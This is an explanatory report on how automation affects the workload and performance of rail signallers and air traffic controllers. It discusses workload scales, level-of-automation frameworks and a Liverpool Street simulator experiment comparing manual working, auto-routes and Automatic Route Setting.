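# Workload and Performance of Rail Signallers and Air Traffic Controllers as Automation Increases

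## What signallers and air traffic controllers do, and how their workload is measured

A rail signaller decides which trains go where, and in what order, over a stretch of railway. An air traffic controller gives pilots the headings, heights and speeds that keep their aircraft apart. In both jobs, machines now do some of the work that operators once did by hand, and human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, want to know how this affects the operators. Automation may make the job lighter and the results better, but it is less obvious that someone who mostly watches a machine can step in when it goes wrong. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, and understanding it requires some knowledge of the two jobs and of the scales researchers use to measure workload.

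### The signaller

Engineers divide a railway line into lengths of track called block sections, and under normal rules only one train may occupy a section at a time. The signaller, called a train traffic controller in Dutch research, authorises trains to move from one section to the next. To send a train through a junction, the signaller sets a route, which moves the points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another) and clears the signals along the way. In *Impact of Automation*, a simulator study of British signallers, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson explain that the hard part on a congested network is deciding the order of trains at junctions and bottlenecks, and recovering when something breaks.

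A safety device called the interlocking prevents the signaller from setting a route that conflicts with one already set. Mechanical interlockings date from the 1800s. An Act of 1889 made them compulsory in Britain, according to *What happens to signal boxes when they retire?*, a history page from Network Rail, which runs the country's rail infrastructure. Computers now do the same job.

The interlocking affects how serious a signaller's mistake can be. *How Useful Are Cardboard Mock-Ups?* (Marshall and Murphy, 2017) describes a 2002 project to merge several signal boxes around Lincoln, which included an analysis of the errors signallers might make. With the planned equipment, which detects trains electrically, errors would at worst tend to delay trains, because the system fails safe. The exception was a signaller failing to notice that a level crossing was still occupied.

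Signallers have used three generations of equipment. In a lever frame, the signaller pulls levers connected by wire to points and signals along the track. With entry-exit panels, introduced in the 1950s, the signaller presses one button where the route starts and another where it ends, and the equipment sets the route. Screens operated with a trackerball and keyboard followed in the 1980s and allowed software to set routes automatically, from simple auto-routes to the timetable-based Automatic Route Setting. Network Rail tells job applicants that signallers in lower grades may still pull levers, while those in higher grades usually work with computers.

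Signallers' workload is heaviest during failures. In the Lincoln project, signal managers rated most single failures, such as a broken set of points, at 9 or 10 on a ten-point workload scale. Much of the work was talking, because the signaller has to coordinate drivers, staff on the ground and repair contractors. The managers thought extra people in the signal box would not help, because only the signaller knows the whole situation.

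### The controller

An en-route controller handles cruising aircraft within a block of airspace called a sector. The aircraft must enter and leave the sector at points and heights agreed with the neighbouring controllers. In between, the controller must keep them apart by a set minimum. In the basic course at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, that minimum is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come closer than this unless someone acts.

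*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS trains air traffic controllers. The five-month course includes about 30 simulator exercises, in which a member of staff plays the pilots over a voice link. Trainees watch a radar display and write their instructions on paper strips, which they also use to spot conflicts. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with other sectors, communication and personal qualities such as resilience after a mistake.

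To pass on safety, trainee controllers must do more than maintain the minimum separation between aircraft. NATS teaches them to give instructions that should keep aircraft separated even if the controller gives no more. For example, if one aircraft needs to climb through the height of another that is crossing its path, the trainee first clears it to climb only to 1,000 feet below the other, and clears the rest of the climb later. If the radio fails in the meantime, the two aircraft still pass safely.

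The method matters because air traffic controllers have no equivalent of interlocking. Software gives warnings, and airliners carry their own collision-avoidance equipment, but nothing physically stops a controller from clearing one aircraft into the path of another. A lapse of attention that would delay a train can therefore use up the safety margin between aircraft.

### What the machines do in 2026

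Controllers have had conflict detection tools for years. These project each flight path forward and flag pairs of aircraft that will come too close. Carvell and colleagues, most of whom work at NATS, wrote in January 2026 that existing tools identify conflicts without suggesting what to do about them, and that no system in operation anywhere automates the controller's decisions.

That second statement is a little too strong for Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which the European agency EUROCONTROL runs and which handles up to 5,500 flights a day. In March 2024 it introduced the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display, or LORD. The centre's earlier software identified possible conflicts and left the controller to find a solution, according to TU Delft (2024), the university whose research led to the new tool. LORD shows the controller which actions are safe and which are unsafe, based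 on the idea of a "solution space". The computer works out which headings and speeds would bring a selected aircraft into conflict and marks them on the display, leaving the rest available. According to *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026), such displays help controllers but do not necessarily make traffic more efficient, and often miss the best solution. The controller still chooses the action, so the first statement, about decisions, holds for Maastricht too.

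EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a planned system for Maastricht that would propose the best solutions and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself. Carvell and colleagues call ARGOS the closest anyone has come to automating controllers' decisions, though it was still a prototype when they wrote. NATS and its university partners are testing their own prototypes in simulation, using an adapted version of the course for trainee controllers.

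The newest system is SMART, an AI-supported planning system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using around Washington on 21 September 2026. On 10 November the FAA announced that it would extend SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the system combines about 200 streams of data on weather, traffic and staffing to predict congestion. Specialists pass its scheduling recommendations to each facility, where local managers accept or reject them. By the FAA's count, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes each. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. The November announcement did not address their questions on testing and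 training. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a planning layer and says controllers remain responsible for separation.

Rail signalling and air traffic control have automated different tasks. British signalling software already chooses the order of trains and sets their routes, while the interlocking blocks unsafe choices. Air traffic software mostly gives controllers information, and they make the decisions. Results from one job therefore need some care when applied to the other.

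### Perceived workload

Perceived workload is operators' own rating, on a scale, of how demanding their work is. It is easily confused with three other things.

Task demand is the work the traffic requires, which depends on how many trains or aircraft there are, how many of their paths cross, and how much notice the signaller or controller gets. Higher demand tends to raise workload, but not always. At Lincoln, signal managers predicted the workload of the merged signal box by moving paper trains across a track diagram. They rated a busy 15 minutes with two signallers on duty at 7 or 8 out of 10. When they considered adding a fourth area, with two more level crossings and more trains to route, the rating fell to 4, because the larger area would give the signallers earlier warning of each train and a spare line for keeping trains apart.

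Buttons and screens have reduced physical effort more than any other part of workload. A shift at a lever frame can tire a signaller's arms but require fairly little thought, while a shift at a screen can be mentally tiring with little physical effort.

Spare capacity is how much more work the operator could take on. Researchers can estimate it with a secondary task, such as cancelling a light that comes on at random during the main work. Slow or missed responses suggest little spare capacity. Researchers can also ask the operator directly. On the Bedford scale, which is used at Lincoln, the operator answers a few yes-or-no questions to reach a rating from 1 (insignificant workload) to 10 (task abandoned).

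Performance is a poor measure of workload. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* that controllers keep their performance steady by working harder as traffic gets more difficult. An operator near the limit of their capacity can therefore get the same score as one with plenty to spare. For this reason, most studies also collect workload ratings, and three rating scales recur.

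| Scale | Form | When operators answer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Workload Scale | One rating from 1 to 9, designed for signallers | During the task, for example every 2 minutes |
| Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) | One rating, usually from 1 (under-used) to 5 (overloaded) | During the task, for example every 2 minutes |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort, frustration | After the task |

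The Integrated Workload Scale has nine descriptions, spaced so that each step represents about the same increase in workload. Researchers can therefore average the ratings and compare differences between them. Signallers give a rating every couple of minutes, so the ratings also show peaks that a single score at the end would hide. Air traffic studies use ISA in a similar way, but the number of points on the scale varies. Navia and colleagues used a version that runs from 1 to 7, so a 4 in their data does not mean the same as a 4 on the usual five-point scale. NASA-TLX does not track workload minute by minute, but its six ratings help show where the workload comes from, for example by separating frustration from time pressure. Some researchers weight the six ratings by importance before combining them, and others add them without weighting.

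Navia and colleagues used both ISA and NASA-TLX to measure the workload of 24 university students with no air traffic control experience, who each worked six 16-minute radar scenarios. Ratings on both scales rose when the number of aircraft increased from six to twelve. The scales agreed less well on the complexity of the airspace. ISA distinguished the simplest airspace from both of the more complex kinds, but NASA-TLX distinguished it only from the middle one.

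People differ in how they use a rating scale, and the same person may use it differently on another day. Ratings given afterwards also depend on memory. Measures taken from the body avoid some of these problems, and in the student experiment pupil size and blink rate accounted for up to 94 percent of the variation in rated workload. Marshall and Murphy, however, judged that such measures do not separate levels of workload very well on their own. Unlike sensor measurements, ratings can also be collected for a workplace that has not been built yet.

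### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what the traffic is doing and will do next. The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used account divides it into noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. A controller might notice that two aircraft are at the same height, understand that their paths cross, and predict that they will meet in four minutes.

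The best-known way to measure situation awareness is to freeze the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions, such as where a particular aircraft was or which two will be in conflict next. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record. Because freezing interrupts the work and relies on memory, some researchers instead ask the questions while the traffic keeps moving and the display stays visible, and time the replies. An operator who answers quickly and correctly either knew already or knew where to look. A third approach is to ask operators how aware they felt, but people do not know what they have missed.

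Eye-tracking measures where people look, which does not always match what they understand. Navia and colleagues examined two conflicts in detail. In the simple one, with two aircraft, the students who failed had mostly not detected the conflict, and they spent little time looking at the aircraft involved. In the harder one, with three aircraft, those who failed looked for a long time but then did too little.

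Rail research is behind in measuring situation awareness. Balfe and colleagues left it out of their experiment, mainly because nobody had validated a way of measuring it for signalling. Their study measured how hard signallers felt they were working and how well the trains ran, but did not directly measure how well the signallers understood the traffic.

### How to read a simulator study

Most of the experiments use a repeated-measures design, in which every participant works under every condition, such as with the automation on and with it off. Researchers can then compare each person's results across conditions, so it matters less that some people are quicker or rate everything higher. They usually vary the order of the conditions between participants so that practice or tiredness isn't mistaken for an effect of the automation. For each condition, they report an average and a standard deviation,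 which measures how widely the scores spread around it. By convention, they call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 times in 100 (written p < 0.05).

A statistically significant difference can be small. In the student experiment, pupil diameter averaged 3.44 millimetres in heavy traffic and 3.41 in light traffic, with a standard deviation of 0.32 in both. The difference is about a tenth of the standard deviation, too small to judge how busy the sector was from a stranger's pupil size. It was still highly significant (p < 0.001) because the experiment compared each person's pupils across the two conditions, and the change was consistent enough to detect.

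The opposite mistake is to conclude that a difference isn't real because it isn't statistically significant. This mistake is easier to make in studies of professionals, who are hard to recruit. Navia and colleagues calculated beforehand that 19 participants would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they had in mind. Balfe and colleagues, working with a short-staffed signal box, recruited six. With so few people, only large differences are likely to reach significance.

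## What makes one level of automation higher than another

Studies of automation usually compare a lower level with a higher one, and researchers at first ranked every system on a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's scale, devised in 1978 for remotely operated robots, has ten levels. At level 1, a person does everything up to the point of handing the job to a computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it announces the action early enough for the person to stop it. At level 10, the computer determines whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

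*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) points out that nearly all of these levels concern choosing an action and carrying it out. The scale therefore has few levels that fit most air traffic software, which collects and interprets information and leaves the rest to the operator.

### Four functions instead of one ladder

The US National Research Council's report *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) described automation along three dimensions: information, decisions and actions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split information in two, making four functions. A machine can do a little or a lot of each.

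- **Information acquisition** is gathering the data. At a low level the machine helps the operator collect it, at a medium level it sorts the data, and at a high level it filters the data, so the operator no longer sees all of it.
- **Information analysis** is working out what the data mean. A low level might project the data forward in time, and a higher one might combine several measurements into a single value.
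- **Decision selection** is choosing what to do. The level rises as the machine narrows the operator's options.
- **Action implementation** is doing it. The level depends on how much of the physical work the machine takes over.

A higher level of automation is not necessarily better. For instance, an operator who sees only filtered data depends on the filter to keep the important information.

### The Rail Automation Model

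Balfe and colleagues adapted the four functions to signalling. They found that the scales published with the original model merged the functions in pairs, with one scale for gathering and analysing information and another for deciding and acting. A system that is strong on analysis but weak on gathering would have no clear place on the first scale. Their Rail Automation Model therefore gives each function its own five-level scale.

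| Level | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Person gathers everything | Person analyses everything | Person makes all decisions | Person carries out all actions |
| Low | Technology assists the person | Computer identifies what needs doing now | Computer helps to keep decisions safe | Machine reduces the physical labour |
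| Medium | Person and computer share the work | Computer also makes basic predictions | Computer applies basic rules to competing demands | Computer carries out actions that need no decision |
| High | Technology provides most of the information | Computer also makes advanced predictions | Computer makes complex decisions in normal circumstances | Computer carries out most actions |
| Full | Technology collects everything | Computer makes full predictions from all the data it needs | Computer makes complex decisions in all conditions | Computer carries out all actions |

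The model can be applied to three ways of working that British signallers use on the same screens. In manual working, the signaller sets a route for every train. With auto-routes, the signaller sets up fixed paths in advance, and the equipment sends each arriving train along the path it has reached. To send a train another way, the signaller has to cancel the auto-route and set a different route.

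Automatic Route Setting (ARS) is more elaborate. It went into service in the late 1980s, first at Liverpool Street in London. *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) explains how it works. Each day ARS downloads the timetable for its area. When a train enters the area, ARS sets the route ahead of it. It also keeps a list of the trains present and the routes they need, and checks the list for conflicts. Two trains conflict if they need the same track in the same direction, the same track in opposite directions, or tracks that cross.

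If two trains need the same route at the same time, ARS calculates a weighted delay for each, using the train's priority, current lateness and expected progress according to the timetable. It then sets the route for the train it calculates will cause the least delay. Simpler software would follow the timetable strictly or let trains through in order of arrival.

The signaller can override ARS in two main ways. They can take a train out of ARS and route it by hand, or place an electronic marker, called a reminder, on a signal to stop ARS from setting any route to or from it. Trains without a complete timetable in the database are outside ARS from the start, and the screen shows them in pink.

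Balfe and colleagues broke the work into ten tasks and recorded who does each one.

| Task | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the train | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify the train | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Recognise that a train needs attention | Signaller | Machine | Machine |
| Check its route | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
| Check its timing | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
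| Check for conflicts | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
| Decide the route | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
| Check that the route is safe | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Decide when to set the route | Signaller | Machine | Machine |
| Set the route | Signaller | Machine | Machine |

Information acquisition is automated to the same high level in manual working, auto-routes and ARS, because the screen shows each train's position and identity in all three. The automation of analysis differs a great deal. Manual working has none, auto-routes detect only that a train has arrived, and ARS compares the positions and delays of all the trains.

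Balfe and colleagues rate both manual working and auto-routes as low on decision selection. Neither is rated "none", because the interlocking blocks unsafe routes in both cases. Auto-routes determine when a route is set, but only by reacting to a train's arrival, and they never choose between trains. ARS does choose between trains, so it is rated well above the other two. On action implementation, the level rises from low for manual working to medium for auto-routes and high for ARS.

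Moving from manual working to auto-routes mainly automates the operation of the controls, while moving from auto-routes to ARS also automates decision-making. The signalling experiment compared these three ways of working.

These ratings depend on how the scales define each function. Balfe drew up an earlier version of the model in 2010, after visiting nine signal boxes and observing about 20 signallers. That version also rates ARS as high on decisions, but only medium on information acquisition, because signallers still got much of their information from paper timetables and telephone calls. It rates ARS as medium on action implementation, the same as manual working on a modern screen with ARS switched off, because the earlier scale counts communication as an action and signallers still had to do that themselves. On the later scale for action implementation, ARS is two levels higher than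 manual working, although the software had not changed in any way that would explain the difference.

### The same exercise in air traffic control

Air traffic tools tend to differ much more in how far they automate analysis and decisions than in how far they automate action. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes two conflict detectors that controllers at Maastricht use. With VERA, the controller selects two aircraft, and the tool extends their current tracks to calculate how close they will come and when. It does not account for height, which the controller has to consider separately. The Near-Term Conflict Alert follows each aircraft's cleared route without being prompted, and if it predicts that two aircraft will come too close within six minutes, it puts an orange diamond on their labels. A resolution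 adviser would go further and suggest an instruction, such as a new heading for one of the aircraft.

The controller's work can be divided up in the same way as the signaller's.

| Task | Radar display only | With a conflict detector | With a resolution adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate and identify aircraft | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Project their paths | Controller | Machine | Machine |
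| Spot conflicts | Controller | Machine | Machine |
| Work out a solution | Controller | Controller | Machine |
| Choose the instruction | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| Give the instruction | Controller | Controller | Controller |

Adding a detector raises the level of information analysis. Adding an adviser raises the level of decision selection, because the controller has a recommended option to accept or refuse. The level of action implementation stays the same unless the system also sends the instruction to the aircraft once the controller approves.

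The rail scales do not describe the adviser well. On decision selection, it best matches the low level, where the computer helps to keep decisions safe. But manual signalling has the same rating because of the interlocking, which only blocks unsafe routes, while an adviser only suggests a solution. In the original model, the level rises as the options narrow, so an adviser with one recommendation would rank above a display that offers several.

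European planners make that distinction in their own scale for air traffic control, which de Rooij reproduces. At Level 0, where they place today's system, automation gathers and analyses information and the controller decides. At Level 1 it offers several options or shows the range of safe ones. At Level 2 it proposes the best solution and carries it out if the controller agrees. At Level 3 it decides and acts by itself, while the controller supervises and can override it. ARS already roughly fits Level 3.

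"Higher automation" can therefore mean quite different things in two studies. When controllers move from a tool that detects problems to one that recommends solutions, they no longer have to think up every solution, but they have to check the recommendations. Signallers who move from manual working to auto-routes use the trackerball less and still decide which train goes where. We could predict little about the controllers' workload from a drop in the signallers'.

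### Systems that have no clear order

Some systems cannot be ranked against each other. Auto-routes carry out many actions with hardly any analysis, while a conflict detector that looks several minutes ahead has a much higher level of analysis but carries out no actions. Adding up the levels would not show which system is higher, because there is no basis for treating a step in analysis as equal to a step in action. De Rooij also notes criticism that numbered levels suggest a sequence for designers to work up through, when they may only be different ways of dividing the work.

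A safe rule is to call one system higher than another only if it is at least as high on all four functions and higher on at least one. By this rule, ARS is higher than auto-routes, and auto-routes are higher than manual working, so the signalling experiment does compare a low, a medium and a high level. But ARS differs from auto-routes on three functions. If signallers do better with ARS, we can't tell from the ranking alone whether its analysis, its decisions or its route setting helped them.

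Another difficulty is that a railway has more than one job to automate. Rail engineers classify how a train is driven on a separate scale, the Grades of Automation. At grade 0 the driver relies on sight, without automatic protection. At grade 1 a person drives, but equipment can stop the train if it goes too fast or passes a stop signal. At grade 2 the train drives itself between stations, and a driver in the cab handles the doors and emergencies. At grade 3 an attendant replaces the driver, and at grade 4 the train needs no staff on board.

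These grades describe how the train is operated, not who sets its route. A train at grade 2 could drive itself up to a junction and wait there for a signaller to set the route by hand. In Britain, by contrast, ARS commonly sets routes for trains with human drivers. A high grade of automation therefore does not show that the signaller has less to do.

### Automating by function or by flight

Each level described so far applies to all the traffic. De Rooij calls this a function-based strategy, in which designers automate one function after another for every flight. The alternative, which de Rooij calls a constraint-based strategy, is to automate some flights completely and leave the others to the controller.

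In cars, for example, adaptive cruise control manages the speed on any road while the driver steers, and it may brake just as the driver is about to pull out to overtake. A self-driving taxi does all the driving, but only within certain areas.

The planned ARGOS system at Maastricht would use both strategies. At its first level, ARGOS would suggest a plan for every flight and wait for the controller's approval. At the second, it would handle the simple flights allocated to it, such as those that cross the sector without changing height. The controller would handle the rest and could take any flight back. At the third level, ARGOS would handle every flight and alert the controller when it could not manage one.

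A single level of automation poorly describes a sector where software handles some flights completely and the controller handles the rest. Suppose the software handles ten of a sector's 20 flights. Calling the sector half automated would equate it with one where the software does half the work on all 20, though the two controllers would have very different jobs. The first would control ten flights and monitor the other ten, while the second would check the software's suggestions for all 20.

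De Rooij favours dividing flights between the software and the controllers, partly because checking the software's suggestions takes effort. To judge whether a suggested solution is safe, a controller may have to analyse the traffic at least as thoroughly as without the suggestion. If the software handles its own flights from start to finish, controllers can concentrate on theirs and stay in practice. De Rooij tested versions of this arrangement in simulators with Maastricht controllers.

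The weak point is that all the flights share the same airspace, so an automated flight may come into conflict with a manual one. De Rooij and colleagues consider three ways to resolve such a conflict. The controller could resolve it, or hand over the manual flight so that the software has both. The software could propose a solution, which would take effect either when the controller accepted it or unless the controller rejected it. Or the software could steer its own flight around the other one. This last option requires the least work from the controller, but it may be inefficient, since moving the manual flight might have caused less disruption. The other two require the controller to think about an automated flight that they have paid little attention to.

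The "manual" flights are not entirely manual either, since De Rooij and colleagues assume that controllers would still get automatic information and conflict alerts for them. In terms of the four functions, the two groups of flights would differ mainly in who decides and who acts.

Signallers can already divide traffic in a similar way by taking individual trains out of ARS. However, ARS handles every train with a usable timetable unless the signaller intervenes, whereas ARGOS at its second level would start with only the simple flights.

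### What the levels leave out

Two systems with the same rating can be very different to work with. ARS decides at the moment a route is needed and sets it at once, so it has no plan to show in advance. The signaller sees the decision only when the route appears on the screen. Signallers can query ARS on a separate screen, but Balfe found that the answers were not always informative, particularly to those who did not fully understand how ARS makes decisions.

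The ratings on the four functions do not cover qualities such as whether operators can see what the automation is doing, understand its decisions and direct it easily. Several of the twelve principles for good automation in Balfe's thesis concern these qualities. If ARS made the same calculations and also displayed the delay it had worked out for each train, its ratings on all four functions would stay the same, but a signaller could see why one train was going first and judge whether to step in. Balfe also doubted whether such a high level of automated decision-making was appropriate for signalling without better analysis and feedback to support it.

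The ratings do not measure how often the automation is right. ARS keeps its high rating during disruption, when its algorithms cannot allow for every circumstance and signallers cannot rely on its decisions.

Researchers disagree less about these gaps than about what to do with the models. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber's critique of levels of automation, accept that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They favour research on the problems that designers of real systems face. Balfe and colleagues kept the four functions to compare systems. However, they concede that feedback, understandability and the style of interaction could all have influenced their results, and that they knew of no technique for representing these factors. Some of their findings may therefore be specific to ARS, and a system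 with the same ratings but better feedback could produce different results.

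## Lower workload and more consistent performance in a signalling experiment

The experiment comparing manual working, auto-routes and ARS took place at Liverpool Street, the London signalling centre where ARS first went into service. Balfe described it in the 2010 thesis, and Balfe and colleagues published a shorter account with a new statistical analysis in 2014. The six participants, all men, had worked at the centre for at least five years and already knew the track layout, timetable and software. Much research on automation instead tests novices on invented tasks.

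### Three runs and a closed platform

The signallers used the centre's training simulator, which has the same screens, trackerball and keyboard as a real workstation. It simulated the Stratford area, the most complex area the centre controls. Each signaller worked the same 30 minutes of the evening peak three times: once by hand, once with auto-routes and once with ARS. After 15 minutes, a signalling expert in the next room announced that platform 8 at Stratford had closed. The signaller then had to send trains around it and limit the delays.

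Each way of working came first for two signallers, second for two and third for two. Scores averaged 81 percent on the first and second runs and 79 percent on the third, so practice did not improve them. Because the scenario was repeated, though, signallers could expect a platform to close in their second and third runs, so the disruption was probably no surprise in 12 of the 18 runs.

The disruption, a platform closure, was also fairly mild. In a trial run, Balfe closed a line instead, and the test signaller's workload hardly rose. Closing the platform raised it more, but still less than Balfe wanted, because the experiment had no telephone calls, which make up much of the work in a real failure. Balfe left them out to isolate the work that passes between the signaller and the software. A busy signaller on the phone might also have broken a safety rule, and Balfe would then have had to decide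 whether to report it. With the platform closure, the interlocking would block any unsafe choice.

### Workload fell at each step

The signallers called out a rating on the nine-point Integrated Workload Scale every two minutes. One researcher logged what they were doing, and the simulator scored each run against the timetable. The main results are below, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
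|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Workload over the whole run | 5.02 (0.69) | 3.82 (0.69) | 2.74 (1.01) |
| Timetable score, percent | 75.17 (3.97) | 81.83 (5.00) | 84.83 (1.94) |
| Routes set by hand, per run | 254 | 81 | 31 |
| Reminders placed or removed, per run | 4 | 6 | 27 |
| Passive monitoring, seconds per 15 minutes | 21.5 | 236 | 365 |

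Balfe and colleagues give manual workload after the closure as 5.52, which is probably a misprint, because they describe the rise from 4.40 as 1.22 points. The figure in the thesis is 5.63, which fits both that rise and the overall mean of 5.02. The difference does not affect any conclusion.

Each step up in automation lowered the average rating by a little over one point. All three differences between the ways of working are significant in the 2014 analysis, while only the difference between ARS and manual working is significant in the thesis. Both analyses used the same ratings, but the thesis treated them as if different people had worked under each condition, which loses the main advantage of a repeated-measures design. The 2014 analysis corrected this.

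Automation lowered workload partly by reducing physical work. Working by hand, a signaller set a route about every seven seconds and used the trackerball for 389 seconds in an average 15 minutes. Auto-routes cut trackerball use to 185 seconds and ARS to 108. But workload ratings did not fall in proportion to trackerball use. Going from manual working to auto-routes reduced trackerball use by 204 seconds and workload by 1.20 points, while going from auto-routes to ARS reduced them by 77 seconds and 1.08 points. Some of the second drop in workload probably came from no longer having to check each train's route and timing. Balfe and colleagues note a similar mismatch in the manual runs, where ratings rose after the closure although the signallers used the trackerball no more than before.

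They conclude that ARS reduces both mental and physical work. The thesis makes a more cautious claim about how ARS reduces mental work. Normal running in this scenario required no complex decisions, and once the platform closed, the signallers blocked ARS or switched it off in the affected area. ARS may have saved them much routine checking, but it had few chances in this experiment to save them from making difficult decisions.

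### Why the rise was steepest under ARS

When the platform closed, workload rose by 1.92 points under ARS, compared with 1.06 with auto-routes and about 1.2 with manual working. Workload under ARS was 1.54 points lower than with auto-routes before the closure and 0.68 points lower afterwards.

Clumsy automation relieves operators when they have little to do and gets in the way when they are busy. The term comes from research on airline pilots. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The aircraft was highly automated for its time. The pilots were enthusiastic about it but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload.

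Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use what they call the escalation principle to explain the problem. When something goes wrong, or events speed up, operators have to take in more information, watch more things and talk to more people. Any work the automation creates, such as giving it new instructions, tends to come at the same time.

In a survey by Sarter and Woods (1993), reported in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Boeing 737-300 pilots described 54 cases of difficulty entering data into the flight computer. Three slightly different versions of its software were in use, and they did not all accept data in the same format. Most often the computer rejected a new height restriction a pilot entered during the approach to an airport, when there was little time to find out why. Some of these cases contributed to aircraft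 being at the wrong height.

ARS created extra work for a different reason. It does not detect when a platform has closed, so it would have kept sending trains there. The signallers had to place reminders on the signals around the platform and start manually routing some trains that ARS had been handling. In the manual runs they were already routing every train, so the closure mostly changed where the trains went.

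A steep rise in workload during a disruption is not enough to show that automation is clumsy. Any system that does most of the work in normal conditions and less of it in a disruption will produce such a rise, because the operator has to take work back. The signallers' average workload rating under ARS was 1.77 before the closure, close to the bottom of the scale, so it had much more room to rise than to fall. The reminders are better evidence of an added burden, since signallers placed or removed them 27 times in a run with ARS and only four times when working by hand.

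Balfe and colleagues suggest another drawback, the mental effort of catching up with the traffic after a quiet spell. This is plausible, but the experiment offers little support for it. Balfe tried a test of situation awareness, which the published paper leaves out. At the end of each run, the researchers switched off the screens and asked the signaller to mark the trains on a blank track diagram. Signallers recalled about as much after each way of working. But nobody had recorded where the trains actually were, so Balfe could not check the answers, and a test at the end of a run could not show how much a signaller knew when the platform closed.

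Whether ARS counts as clumsy depends on how strictly one defines the word. It saved less work during the disruption than before it, so Balfe and colleagues say it could be considered clumsy. But it never made the work harder than manual working. Even after the closure, the average rating with ARS was lower than the average with manual working before the closure. Balfe therefore declined to use the label in the thesis.

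The signallers whom Balfe interviewed were more critical of ARS, and several said it made disruptions harder to handle. The experimental results may differ from their accounts because the experiment included no telephone calls. Balfe suspected that the main difficulty was restraining ARS while also answering everyone who wanted to know about the delay.

Another reason for caution is that the platform closure always came halfway through, because delays would have lingered even if the platform had reopened. Its effect on workload therefore cannot be separated from the effects of 15 more minutes at the controls and of the traffic scheduled next. This does not explain why workload rose more steeply under ARS, since the same timetable ran every time, but the size of each rise is at best a rough guide to the closure's effect. Some signallers' ratings did not rise at all, which the averages obscure.

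Real shifts last for hours, and the effects of a disruption may take more than 15 minutes to build up. The experiment does not show whether ARS would have kept its small advantage over auto-routes as delays spread to more trains.

### Auto-routes brought most of the gain in punctuality

The simulator's score reflects the minutes of delay a signaller caused and recovered. The average score was 75.17 percent with manual working, 81.83 with auto-routes and 84.83 with ARS. Scores were significantly higher with both kinds of automation than with manual working. The three-point difference between auto-routes and ARS was not significant, and two of the six signallers got their best score with auto-routes.

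Auto-routes therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement, probably by reducing delays in route setting. Setting 254 routes in half an hour takes time, and a train waits at a red signal while the signaller is busy elsewhere. Better machine decisions cannot explain this part of the improvement, because auto-routes never decide which train goes first. Balfe and colleagues accept that the lower manual scores may come from slow route setting rather than poor judgement.

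This matters to anyone deciding what to buy, because ARS needs a complete timetable database and a separate set of programmed rules for each workstation, while auto-routes need neither. Balfe and colleagues conclude that the advantage of ARS over auto-routes is smaller than one would expect from its extra cost and complexity. I would not treat the two as equal, though, because six signallers are too few to rule out a real difference of three points.

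The simulator could produce only one score for the whole run, so any advantage of ARS over auto-routes might have come mostly before the closure or mostly after it. The signalling expert was supposed to rate performance throughout, which might have settled this. However, he rated the first two signallers on a three-point scale and the other four on a nine-point scale, so Balfe had to discard his ratings.

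### How consistent the scores were

The signallers' scores were also closer together with ARS, an apparent advantage that Balfe and colleagues consider the system's main benefit for performance. Consistency can mean that different operators perform similarly, or that one operator performs similarly on different occasions. Each signaller worked only once with each system, so the experiment can measure only the first kind.

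The measure of consistency is the standard deviation of the six signallers' scores, and a smaller value means more consistent performance. To calculate it, one takes each signaller's distance from the average, squares it, adds up the six squares, divides by five and takes the square root. The standard deviation was 3.97 points with manual working, 5.00 with auto-routes and 1.94 with ARS. Consistency did not improve steadily as automation increased, because auto-routes, the middle level, had the widest spread.

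Balfe and colleagues tested the differences between the average scores but not the differences in spread. The variances, calculated for this report from their standard deviations, are 25.0 for auto-routes and 3.8 for ARS, a ratio of about 6.6. If two separate groups of six people had no true difference in spread, the larger variance would be more than about 7.15 times the smaller in 5 percent of experiments. The observed ratio is just below that threshold. For manual working and ARS, the ratio is only about 4.2.

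The ratio for auto-routes would pass a one-sided test, which has a lower threshold of about 5.05. But that test is appropriate only if the researchers predicted beforehand that ARS would have the smaller spread, and their hypotheses covered workload, average performance and monitoring, but not consistency. Choosing the most and least variable of three conditions after seeing the results also makes a large ratio more likely by chance.

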